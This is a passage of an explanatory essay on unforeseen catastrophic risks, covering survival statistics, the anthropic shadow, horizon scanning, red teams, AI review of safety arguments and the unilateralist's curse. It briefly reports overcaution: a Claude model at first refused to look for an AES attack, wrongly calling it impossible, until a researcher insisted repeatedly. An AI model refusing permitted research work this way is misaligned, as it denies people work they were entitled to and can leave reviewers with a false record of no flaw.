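Suppose that every invention has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that *n* inventions in a row are safe is $(1-p)^n$. By a common statistical convention, we can reject any value of *p* that would make such a record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value we cannot reject satisfies

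$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 safe inventions, the limit is 0.3 per cent each. If the risk really were that high, humanity would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through another 1,000.

This is an upper limit, and the true risk could be zero. To estimate the risk, we need to decide how likely each value of *p* seemed before anyone invented anything. If we treat all values as equally likely, as the mathematician Laplace did for similar problems, the chance that the next invention is catastrophic is 1 in *n* + 2, or about 0.1 per cent, and the chance that the next 1,000 are all safe is about one half. These figures are probably too pessimistic, since few people would start out thinking that a 90 per cent risk per invention was as plausible as a tiny one.

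The count of safe inventions is also debatable. We can learn little from most inventions, such as a new bicycle design, about the few that disturb nature in a novel way. If only 20 past inventions created unprecedented physical conditions, the limit for the next one of that kind rises to 14 per cent. Some recent inventions may not belong in the count because any harm from them has not had time to appear. CFCs, for example, had been on sale for about 40 years before the ozone warning.

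The most important assumption is that future inventions resemble past ones. Bostrom admits that a simple urn is unrealistic. In a more realistic version, the balls have textures that give clues to their colour, some are tied together, and the urn is a long tube, so certain balls come out only after others. If the black balls are further down the tube, a thousand safe draws from the top are very little evidence about them. Before 1945, for example, every explosive people had used released chemical energy, and no number of safe tests of these explosives could have shown what a nuclear explosive would do.

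Future inventions might also be safer than past ones, because some inventions reduce the danger from others, as vaccines do for new diseases. If every invention carried the same risk, however small, disaster would become almost certain if people kept inventing for long enough. If instead this century's risk were 1 per cent and the risk halved in each later century, the total for all time would be less than 2 per cent.

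### Does our own survival count as evidence?

Only survivors can examine the record of past disasters, which can make disasters look rarer than they are. This bias is called an observation selection effect. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out that even if some cosmic disaster sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, everyone who existed would still find that their own planet had survived. They conclude that the Earth's long survival does not show that such disasters are rare, and they look for evidence that avoids this bias.

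For dangers such as strangelets and black holes, other planets and stars provide evidence about the risk, because their destruction need not have affected us. Astronomers would have noticed if Mercury or Neptune had collapsed, and they can see stars that have survived for more than 10 billion years. Vacuum decay is harder to rule out this way, because a bubble of decayed vacuum would reach us as soon as the light from the regions it had destroyed.

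Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Habitable planets began forming billions of years earlier. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would have lasted long enough to produce a planet as late as ours, and almost all observers would live on older ones. Let $f(t)$ be the rate at which habitable planets form at time *t*, and let *τ* be the average time before a region is destroyed. The planets on which observers find themselves then have formation dates distributed as

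$$f(t)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

If such disasters struck a given place once every 1.1 billion years on average, only one observer in a thousand would live on a planet that formed as late as the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that such disasters strike a given place less than about once in a billion years.

Kent objected, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005), that the argument fails for any danger that strikes only planets that already exist. If asteroids destroy planets at a constant rate, an early planet and a late one have the same chance of lasting four billion years, so we can't infer the rate from the Earth's formation date. In their extended paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the date mainly for vacuum decay. Kent's objection is much weaker for vacuum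 decay, because a bubble also prevents new planets from forming in the region it has crossed.

Kent also disputed their limit of one in a trillion per year for the risk from accelerators. The limit depends on the assumption that dangerous collisions happen at least 1,000 times as often in nature as in a laboratory. Under the most cautious assumptions in the safety review of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, they happen only about ten times as often, which would raise the limit to one in ten billion per year.

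Even if Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning is right, it covers few unseen risks. They write that their limits do not generally apply to disasters that are possible only after people develop a particular technology, such as engineered microbes.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the worry to disasters that people might survive. Suppose that in a given period there is a probability *P* of a huge volcanic eruption, and a probability *Q* that humanity survives it. Among the histories in which people still exist afterwards, the share that contain an eruption is

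$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

If *P* is one half and *Q* is one tenth, this share is 1 in 11, so survivors would find eruptions in their past 5.5 times less often than eruptions happen. This factor is larger for deadlier events. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone. They named the effect the anthropic shadow because it hides the worst disasters from anyone who could look for them.

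In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that survivors do not need to correct for this. Thomas accepts the calculation and agrees that survivors tend to see fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest, but argues that it leaves out the evidence their survival gives for a low true rate, and that the two effects cancel.

Compare a dangerous world, where *P* is one half, with a mild one, where *P* is 1 in 11. In both, each eruption has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. The chance of lasting 11 periods is 0.14 per cent in the dangerous world and 39 per cent in the mild one. If survivors thought both worlds equally likely beforehand, and then find exactly one eruption in those 11 periods, they should now think the mild world about 72 times as likely as the dangerous one, so they would be badly wrong to multiply the observed frequency by 5.5.

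Thomas compares the survivors to a man who tosses a coin many times to find out whether it is fair. His dog might bark each time the coin lands heads. Once the man has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence. Likewise, once people have counted the eruptions, they learn nothing more about how often eruptions happen from the fact that none was fatal.

Someone could still object that the cases differ because the man would have existed whether or not the dog barked. An online essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, answers this with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000, but the player does not know which is which. A player who survives the first shot must play again and can keep the same gun or switch. Keeping it gives about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, while switching gives about 1 in 1,000.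 It would be strange to insist that the player had learned nothing from surviving. The essay finds that the shadow returns only if there are many inhabited planets and people reason as if they were a random sample of observers at exactly the same stage of history. It gives no good reason to choose that group over a wider one.

Thomas's argument is more convincing, but his conclusion is only modestly reassuring. If he is right, we can learn from a safe record as we would from a run of coin tosses, but even 1,000 safe inventions would leave a possible risk of up to 0.3 per cent for each invention. The selection effect also matters less for disasters that leave many people alive. A catastrophe that killed 15 per cent of humanity would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation, and billions of people would remember it.

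We have a much longer record of surviving natural dangers than technological ones. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates the natural risk from the roughly 200,000 years that our species has existed. If nature had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, the odds against our lasting this long would be more than a million to one. But only 81 years have passed since the first atomic bomb. If we rule out only those levels of risk that would have given us less than a 5 per cent chance of surviving those years, the annual risk of extinction from everything invented since could still be as high as about 3.6 per cent.

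### Putting a number on the unforeseen

The best-known estimate comes from Toby Ord, the philosopher who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimated about a 1 in 30 chance that unforeseen human-caused dangers would bring about an existential catastrophe within a century, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. That is about 30 times his estimate for nuclear war and a third of his estimate for AI. He described all his estimates as rough and thought that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Kent notes that Ord has since raised his estimate for nuclear war somewhat.

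Ord explained why the category deserves a large share by asking what scientists in 1930 would have listed as the main threats to humanity over the next hundred years. They would have missed most of the human-caused dangers in his book, since nobody had yet discovered nuclear fission or built an electronic computer. He did not derive his figure for the category from a formula.

This is good evidence that people fail to foresee new dangers decades ahead, but weaker evidence for the 1 in 30 estimate, because none of the dangers missing from the 1930 list has yet caused an existential catastrophe. Those dangers also did not stay hidden. For example, physicists had thought about what an atomic bomb might do, including to the atmosphere, before anyone could build one. So the unforeseen dangers in Ord's category need not become unseen risks, and they also include weapons that somebody might one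 day use on purpose.

Yann LeCun has complained that any figure for the risk of extinction from AI is a wild guess, and this applies even more to dangers nobody has named. Experience can't correct the guess in time to be useful. By the rule for safe draws, humanity would need about 90 safe centuries to reject a risk of 1 in 30 per century. Bostrom's hypothesis is even harder to refute, because however many safe balls people draw, the black one might still be in the urn. But leaving unforeseen dangers out of a total amounts to estimating their risk at zero, and the 1930 list is a strong reason not to do that. Ord's figure is best read as a judgement that the category matters about as much as the leading named dangers.

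Some researchers have tried to avoid guesswork by estimating the risk from all causes together. The doomsday argument assumes that we are probably typical of all the people who will ever live. We would be unusually early if humanity had an enormous future, so the argument implies that a short future is more likely. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses a version of it to conclude that the risk of global catastrophe is now above 0.2 per cent a year, which adds up to about 18 per cent over a century. The result depends heavily on whom we count as "people like us", which is why Bostrom rejects the argument, as *Against Anthropic Shadow* explains. The estimate also does not show how much of the risk comes from dangers that nobody has imagined.

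### Would AI speed up the draws?

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Total research effort now grows by less than 5 per cent a year, but they estimate that the cognitive work AI systems do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the work people do. Total research effort would therefore grow far more quickly once AI contributes about as much as people.

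If the same inventions arrived ten times faster, a danger of 1 in 30 per century would become 1 in 30 per decade. The risk from each invention would not change, and humanity would be just as likely to survive all of them. But the risk from each would rise if people had less time to examine it. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining that the events of 1925 to 2025 took only ten years. The United States would have bombed Hiroshima three months after launching the Manhattan Project. On the same timescale, the physicists who began to worry about the atmosphere in 1942 would have had less than four months to settle the question before the first test.

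Human thought and institutions would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to technology advancing at its historical pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Some harms also take a fixed time to appear, however fast research goes. If a new chemical took as long as CFCs did to arouse suspicion, people would by then have adopted 400 years' worth of other inventions.

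AI could also make each draw safer by checking more of the reasoning behind it, as Huang's system did when it redid the calculations in published physics papers. It is unclear which effect would be larger, and the answer may differ between fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the greatest acceleration in subjects that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology. They expect less in high-energy physics, so the classic example of an unseen risk, which comes from that field, may be among the least affected.

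Kent is concerned with a different kind of physics. In his 2026 essay, he suggests that people may have only about 30 years left to steer fundamental research before AI takes over. He thinks it unlikely that particle physics will reveal a new way to release energy, but more plausible that a theory deeper than quantum mechanics will allow much more powerful computers, and with them more powerful AI. He gives his own credences, meaning how likely he thinks each hypothesis is:

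| Hypothesis | Kent's credence |
|---|---|
| Physics allows measurements that quantum theory does not | 10% |
| These measurements make much more powerful computing possible in theory | 4% |
| They do so in practice in the medium term | 1% |
| New physical laws are connected with consciousness | 20% |
| These laws make much more powerful computing possible in theory | 12% |
| They do so in practice in the medium term | 1% |

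Kent expects many readers to find these numbers high. The physicist Renato Renner has bet him 100 cases of wine to one that physics will not go beyond standard quantum measurement by 2040, odds that are attractive to Renner only if he puts the chance below about 1 per cent. Kent replies that scientists have always tended to be overconfident in their current theories. He argues that even probabilities a thousand times smaller than his could justify the research, provided that worries about Pascal's mugging do not greatly reduce the weight we should give to such small chances.

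These probabilities are for a transformative discovery, not a disaster. Kent thinks the discovery could be very good or very bad, depending on who makes it and when. He wants people to make it while they are still designing AI systems and can build in safeguards, rather than leave it to an AI that is already redesigning itself.

However, looking for the discovery sooner also means making it sooner. If the new physics made AI much more powerful, companies could use it before anyone had learned to control the resulting AI, and people would have less time to work on safety. Kent's case therefore depends on how well people could steer AI once they had the discovery, and he writes that expert opinion on this "ranges from hubris to despair".

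## How can researchers look for dangers that nobody has named?

Researchers usually start by asking a varied group of experts what might be coming, then sift the answers. This can work if at least one person in the group has some idea of the danger. If nobody does, researchers can still ask whether a new technology has features that made earlier ones dangerous, or appoint people to look for flaws in the argument that it is safe. AI systems are now very good at finding errors in calculations, but there is less evidence that they can tell when a calculation leaves out something important.

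### From 83 suggestions to 20

Horizon scanning is a structured search by a panel for emerging developments that could matter later. Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) describe one such exercise in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*. The organisers recruited 38 people from six continents and asked each for two to five issues that were novel, plausible and likely to have a large impact. After merging duplicates, they had 83 issues.

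Each participant then privately gave every issue a different score out of 1,000 and said whether they had heard of it before. Some people score generously and others harshly, so the organisers converted each score *x* to

$$z=\frac{x-\bar{x}}{s}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of that person's scores and *s* is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. They averaged the results for each issue and kept the top 41.

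At least two participants, called "cynics", did background research on each of these issues. In October 2019, 25 of the participants met in Cambridge and discussed each issue for about ten minutes. To avoid swaying the group, the person who had proposed an issue stayed silent until at least three others had spoken. Everyone then scored the issues again anonymously, and the top 20 became the final list.

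The discussion changed many people's minds. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had been outside the top 20 in the first round. The second ranking was not necessarily better, since nobody could yet know which issues would matter.

The organisers had also secretly asked two participants to act as devil's advocates by proposing more speculative issues. The pair suggested nine, and four reached the final list, whereas two average participants would have had about one issue on it. Two people are a tiny sample, but the result suggests that experts may have unusual ideas they do not mention unless someone asks.

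### What the panels left out

On average, about 70 per cent of the participants had already heard of each issue. This kind of scan mostly collects what some specialists know and passes it on to others. That helps when outsiders know of a danger and the people in charge do not, but it helps much less when the danger is new to everyone.

Mirror life was not on the final list, although synthetic biologists had met in Virginia to propose mirror bacteria only eight months before the Cambridge meeting. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017), an earlier scan, did not list it either. Its panel of 27 people cut 70 issues to 20. They left out some topics as too improbable, difficult or distant, including xenobiology, the attempt to build life with unfamiliar chemistry, which would cover mirror organisms. They acknowledged that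 these same qualities can make a topic worth scanning for, and suggested a separate exercise for such topics.

One issue on the panel's final list was the rewriting of the genetic code. Nearly all life uses the same code, and biologists have begun to change it in bacteria, partly to protect the bacteria from viruses. Wintle and colleagues warned that this might create invulnerable microbes that could grow unchecked in nature. Adamala and colleagues later feared much the same of mirror bacteria, which natural viruses could not infect either. The panel had described an important part of the danger more than a year before the Virginia meeting, but in a different organism.

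The scoring method may also remove the issues that matter most for unseen risks. Wintle and colleagues measured how far participants agreed in the first round, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). They found 0.15, which is low, though too high to be chance. When opinions differ this much, averaging favours an issue that everyone finds fairly interesting over one that a single person thinks could end civilisation and the others dismiss. Wintle and colleagues partly guarded against this by letting participants rescue issues that were about to drop out, and the group rescued two. Researchers looking for unseen risks could also keep the issues with the most divided scores.

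### Estimating what a scan missed

Suppose that 100 experts each nominate one hazard, and that 12 of them name a hazard nobody else named. The Good-Turing rule estimates the chance that the next nomination will be new. Alan Turing devised it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good later published it. If *N* is the number of nominations and $N_1$ is the number of hazards named exactly once, then

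$$P(\text{new})\approx\frac{N_1}{N}=\frac{12}{100}=12\%$$

This works because we can pick one of the 100 nominations at random and treat it as the last to arrive. It would have named a new hazard only if nobody else had named the same one, which is true of 12 of the 100.

A related formula, from the statistician Anne Chao, gives a rough minimum for the number of hazards that such experts could have named but did not. If $N_2$ hazards came up exactly twice, and $N_2$ is 6, the minimum is

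$$\frac{N_1^2}{2N_2}=\frac{12^2}{2\times6}=12$$

We can roughly apply the first rule to the scan by Kemp and colleagues. Of its 83 issues, 10 combined more than one suggestion and 73 came from a single person. The panel made at least 93 suggestions and, at five each, at most 190. The chance that the next suggestion would be new was therefore between about 40 and 80 per cent, so the panel was far from running out of ideas.

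The rule assumes that each nomination is an independent draw from the same fixed pool, but lists of hazards break this assumption. Experts read the same papers and repeat the same well-known worries, so fewer hazards are nominated only once and the list looks more complete than it is. Asking for novelty has the opposite effect, because people hold back ideas they expect others to suggest. The result also depends on how finely the organisers divide the subject, since counting "engineered viruses" as one hazard turns many separate nominations into duplicates.

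The rule's worst problem is that it leaves out dangers that nobody on the panel could have thought of. A hundred synthetic biologists might keep naming the same hazards until the estimate fell almost to zero, and an immunologist could still name one they had all missed. The rule also counts a minor nuisance and the end of civilisation as one hazard each. A low estimate is only weak evidence that the list is complete, though a high one is a good reason to keep asking.

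### Questions to ask about anything new

Researchers can also start with the technology and ask whether it shares the features that made other things dangerous. Earlier cases suggest three questions:

| Question | Heavy-ion collider | CFCs | Bacteria with a rewritten genetic code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nature already do this? | Yes, though the debris often moves faster | No | No |
| Could it copy itself or grow? | Only if it made something like a dangerous strangelet | No | Yes |
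| Could people stop it? | Probably not, once a strangelet was growing | Not quickly, because the gases stay in the air for decades | Perhaps, if the designers built in a weakness |

A close natural equivalent to a new technology is reassuring, as it was for particle colliders. The lack of one is little reason for alarm by itself, since most synthetic materials have no natural equivalent and have caused no global harm.

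Wintle and colleagues give self-copying as one reason why a biological product may be more hazardous than a vat of chemicals.

If people can stop a technology, they have a chance to learn from a mistake. Biologists can make recoded bacteria depend on an artificial nutrient, so the cells die without it. Gene drives are engineered genes that spread through a wild population because nearly all offspring inherit them. Biologists have proposed a safer version called a "daisy drive", whose parts separate over several generations until the spread stops. Wintle and colleagues caution that the ecosystem such a technology enters also affects whether people can reverse it.

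These questions might have led someone in the 1930s to ask what eventually happens to a gas that reacts with almost nothing, as Rowland asked 40 years later. They would have been much less useful before Castle Bravo, because the designers already knew that a hydrogen bomb was new and dangerous. Their mistake concerned one reaction inside the bomb, and someone has to examine the details to find a mistake like that.

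People in the field know these details best. The Future of Humanity Institute's 2014 brief proposed that governments pay scientists and engineers to report on the risks of their own field, including exactly which circumstances would lead to harm and how much the conclusions depend on the assumptions. It also proposed an official contact to whom they could report concerns anonymously. But scientists can miss dangers in their own field, as the designers of mirror bacteria did.

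### A blue team and a red team

Ord and colleagues recommend dividing a safety assessment between two groups, an idea they credit to the physicist Francesco Calogero. A "blue team" of experts tries to estimate the risk objectively, while a "red team" of devil's advocates tries to show that the danger is real. The teams then criticise each other's work and revise their models and estimates, repeating this several times.

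The main purpose of having a red team is to reduce unconscious bias. Scientists who hope for a particular answer tend to stop checking once they get it, and those who assess an experiment often want it to go ahead. The red team has the opposite incentive. Its members can also look beyond the blue team's argument and ask what else would have to be true for the experiment to cause a disaster.

Kent, Tegmark and Bostrom found mistakes in the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider without being asked to look for them. An official red team might have found them sooner.

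Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that assessors test their methods on smaller, more common disasters. A method that predicts large asteroid impacts, for example, should also predict the right number of small ones. They say such measures could often make errors less likely by several orders of magnitude. This seems too optimistic for a red team alone. To make an undetected flaw 1,000 times less likely, the team would have to catch 999 of every 1,000 flaws. In the trials described earlier, peer reviewers caught at most a third of the errors planted in manuscripts. A red team has more time and a stronger motive, but if its members learned the same physics as the blue team, they may share its mistakes.

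### How good are early warnings?

Finding a danger is of little use if nobody acts on the warning. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late lessons from early warnings*, which examined whether people could have acted soon enough to prevent harm from a selection of health and environmental hazards. A second volume in 2013 added 20 case studies, including one on lead in petrol. According to UN-SPIDER's *Early Warning*, that volume found that people had often suppressed or ignored the first signs of danger.

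These histories show that a correct warning can still fail to prevent harm. But the agency chose cases in which the harm turned out to be real, so we can't use them to estimate how often warnings are right. A reader of only these cases might conclude that governments should act on every alarm.

The European Environment Agency's second volume partly addresses this in a chapter by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, "The precautionary principle and false alarms". They examined 88 cases in which critics said regulators had acted against a danger that did not exist, and found only four clear false alarms. One was the 1976 American vaccination campaign against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In many of the other cases, the danger was real or scientists had not settled the question.

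Hansen and Tickner studied alarms that had become controversial, usually because someone had acted on them. Many other false warnings may have attracted so little attention that nobody later complained about them, so we can't conclude from this sample that only 4 warnings in 88 are false.

A fairer test is to record predictions first and check them later. In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) checked 15 topics from a 2009 scan of threats and opportunities for wildlife conservation. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had a small effect, and three had not emerged. Kemp and colleagues cite a similar test in health care, in which a panel's forecasts were accurate for 14 of 18 issues.

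These results are good, but they cover only topics the panels had listed. To measure what a panel missed, someone would have to list the important developments of the following decade and count those the panel had not named. Sutherland had also led the original scan, so the judges were not entirely independent. Neither test provides much evidence about unseen risks, because a panel may be good at spotting gradual trends such as plastic pollution but poor at spotting a rare catastrophe.

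Researchers could learn more easily from past scans if panels kept comparable records. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* notes that health researchers still have no standard guidance on reporting how they identify, select and rank new technologies.

### What AI can check

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures. Digital signatures let a computer verify who sent a message, and HAWK's designers meant it to resist even quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The model found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in that kind of cryptography.

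Mathematicians had already proved that a certain hidden symmetry would make HAWK easier to attack, but nobody knew whether it could be found efficiently. One copy of the model rejected the idea as infeasible. A second copy found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the work needed to recover a key from about $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026).

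This is encouraging for safety reviews because confidence in a signature scheme, like confidence in many safety arguments, rests on capable people having looked for a flaw and failed to find one. But researchers could easily check the attack on HAWK by running it, and they can't test an AI's objection to a safety argument that directly when the danger is a planetary catastrophe.

Anthropic's second result, an improved attack on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, is a closer comparison because nobody could run that attack in practice. The model took about a week to find the attack, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. If AI systems raise objections to safety arguments much faster than people can assess them, a sound objection may go unread among many mistaken ones.

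The model had also refused to look at first. It said that AES was the most-studied cipher in existence and that improving on the known attacks was impossible, and the researcher had to insist several times before it tried. A safety reviewer who accepted the first answer would have recorded that the AI had found no flaw.

AI systems are also good at physics calculations. Chandra and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of their 50 problems for an average of less than $3 each. A world expert would typically need up to a day for one. Their test also exposed errors in some of the experts' own solutions. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade other leading physics tests and found that some of the evaluations themselves were broken. At these prices, laboratories have little excuse not to have several AI systems redo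 every calculation in a safety report.

Choosing the right calculation is harder. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists reach a well-defined calculation only after they have chosen a theory and decided what to ask of it. The researchers think AI systems still need people for those earlier steps. The only problem that no system solved required working backwards from a curve to the equation that could have produced it, though its wording was also slightly tricky. In a four-dimensional problem, weaker systems copied formulas meant for five dimensions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, asked models to work out what follows when the conditions of a theory change. Four of the five models completed more of these problems when they had tools, but they still made conceptual errors and left out parts of the argument.

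The same limit applies to computer-checked proofs. A proof checker can confirm that every step follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. If the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had assumed that lithium-7 was inert, a computer could have verified a proof that the yield would be about six megatons. If a safety argument has a 1 per cent chance of a calculation error and a separate 1 per cent chance of a wrong model, a perfect proof checker would remove only the first, reducing the total chance of a flaw from about 2 per cent to 1 per cent.

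AI systems could also suggest new hazards, which is a different task from checking. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* (Seymour, Tolley and colleagues, 2026) compares panels of experts with automated searches of online text. Automated searches cover far more material but need suitable keywords, while experts can notice hazards that have no established name yet. Language models depend less on keywords, but suggestions from copies of one model are not independent, so the Good-Turing rule could make their list look far more complete than it is.

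### When publishing a danger makes it worse

Researchers who reveal a hidden danger may help someone cause the harm deliberately. Bostrom calls this risk an information hazard. In the terms used by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, publication can turn an unseen risk into an accident risk among careful groups and a malicious risk among others.

Anthropic had a fairly easy case, because nobody was using HAWK yet and the weakened version of AES protects no real data. The company told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies of its findings to the American government and industry partners, and published the attack in late July. It asked what researchers should do if a model breaks a cipher that people depend on, and said the answer would need input from governments, universities and industry.

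Defenders can often fix a software flaw before attackers learn the details, but people could not repair the biosphere that way if someone learned how to make an organism that escapes its natural enemies. Researchers who find such a danger could first tell the few groups able to trigger it, or publish the conclusion without the details that would help someone act on it. But leaving out details makes the claim harder to check, and critics may reasonably refuse to stop promising work over an argument they cannot read. Complete secrecy is also dangerous, because other laboratories may continue their work without knowing what it could cause.

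## Who should decide whether work with unknown dangers goes ahead?

The people who want to do the work usually decide, along with whoever pays for it. When several groups could each go ahead alone, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to do so. Critics of the Large Hadron Collider asked judges to overrule its builders, but American courts dismissed their case without considering whether the machine was safe. Legislators have begun to regulate advanced AI, but their rules mostly address dangers that developers can already foresee.

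### The most optimistic group decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that 20 nations are each able to cool the Earth by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, which affects everyone. All 20 may want what is best for the world, and their estimates of the net benefit may be right on average. But the decision to spray depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high, a problem they call the unilateralist's curse.

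In the model, each group estimates a project's value with some random error and goes ahead if its estimate is positive. Let *p* be the chance that a group wrongly judges a harmful project worthwhile. If *N* groups make independent errors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

$$P=1-(1-p)^N$$

Suppose that 20 groups each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous project safe. Then

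$$P=1-0.95^{20}\approx0.64$$

Each group is 95 per cent likely to get it right, yet the project will probably go ahead.

The 64 per cent figure holds only if the groups err independently. Groups that read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. If all 20 were always right or wrong together, the chance of at least one error would be 5 per cent, but they would gain nothing by consulting each other.

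One of the paper's historical cases is the spread of rabbits in Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century, the country had almost no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that "the introduction of a few rabbits could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

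The curse is a problem when some people suspect a danger and others dismiss it. It has less to do with dangers that nobody suspects, since every group would then go ahead.

### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone who cares about the common good and could act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to do this.

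The groups can share their data and reasoning, but they may not know of each other, the information may itself be dangerous, and people often still disagree after a full discussion.

A group can also correct its estimate without talking to anyone. Experienced bidders at an auction know that the winner has often overestimated what the item is worth, so they bid less than their own estimate. Similarly, a group can ask what it would believe if it learned that every other group had decided against the project. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious to be when the values of possible projects vary around zero about as much as the groups' errors do. With two groups, each should go ahead only if its estimate is more than 0.54 times the size of a typical error. With four groups, the threshold rises to the full size of a typical error.

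This caution blocks fewer good projects than one might expect. If four groups each act on any positive estimate, a harmful project with a true value of −1 has about a 50 per cent chance of going ahead. The higher threshold reduces that chance to about 9 per cent. A good project with a value of +1 would still go ahead 94 per cent of the time, because only one of the four groups has to approve it.

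Finally, the groups can keep their own opinions but let someone else decide. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though few people would accept that rule. A majority vote is more practical. In the example with 20 groups, the chance that most of them are wrong is about one in two billion if their errors are independent.

It is less clear who should vote. A vote among everyone able to carry out the project would leave out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. Most biologists who could build a mirror organism, for example, would have chosen to work towards one. Such a vote would also leave out the millions who might suffer the consequences.

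### Would deference block valuable work?

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their principle, because much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most officials with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this admission as a reason to reject the principle.

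Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. They also suggest that earlier scholars were far too deferential, so a bias towards acting alone partly corrected a stronger bias against it. Scientists now win prizes for being original and first, and the old bias against acting alone may have largely disappeared.

The examples of useful defiance also tend to involve lower stakes than the projects discussed here. A scientist who publishes an unpopular theory can be wrong without hurting many people, and others can correct the mistake. If an experiment might cause a global catastrophe, the harm from one maverick's mistake could outweigh the benefits of all the other mavericks' successes.

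But requiring everyone to agree can stop work that should go ahead. If 20 reviewers can each veto a safe and valuable project, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues count this as another form of the unilateralist's curse, and give the vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

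### The lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop work on the LHC. They argued that the American government, which had helped pay for the collider, had not carried out the environmental review that American law requires for major federal actions. In September the judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. The United States had paid only a small share of the cost and did not control the project, so the collider was not a major federal action.

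An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. It held that a speculative fear of future harm did not give Wagner the right to sue, and that an American environmental review could not have prevented the alleged harm because CERN ran the machine. Suing CERN was also difficult, because it is an intergovernmental organisation with legal immunity in its host countries, Switzerland and France.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came closer to the scientific question when it rejected a citizen's complaint in 2010. The judges wanted a coherent account of how the collider could cause a disaster, and they did not accept a general distrust of physical laws or the enormous size of the alleged harm as a substitute. Otherwise anyone could halt any research by inventing a suitable warning. This rule is a reasonable defence against invented dangers, but it also prevents a court from protecting anyone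 against a danger whose mechanism is unknown.

### How a judge could weigh the danger

The legal scholar Eric Johnson wrote *The Black Hole Case* partly because no court seemed likely to rule on the collider's safety. He wanted to give judges a method for the next such case, which he thought might involve genetic engineering, nanotechnology or AI.

He argues that the usual tests break down. In 1986 Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, wrote a formula for deciding whether to halt an activity until a trial. The judge should halt it if

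$$P\,H_p>(1-P)\,H_d$$

Here *P* is the chance that the person suing wins at trial. $H_p$ is the harm that person suffers if the judge wrongly lets the activity continue, and $H_d$ is the harm to the other side if the judge wrongly stops it. When $H_p$ includes the death of everyone on Earth, even a tiny *P* is enough for the judge to stop the activity, so almost any doomsday claim would succeed, which is the same difficulty as in Pascal's mugging.

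Expert witnesses are of little help because, as Johnson observes, every potential expert has a personal stake, whether in a scientific career or in not being killed by a black hole. Nearly 9,000 physicists were officially involved in CERN's experiments, and CERN said that half the world's particle physicists went there for their research.

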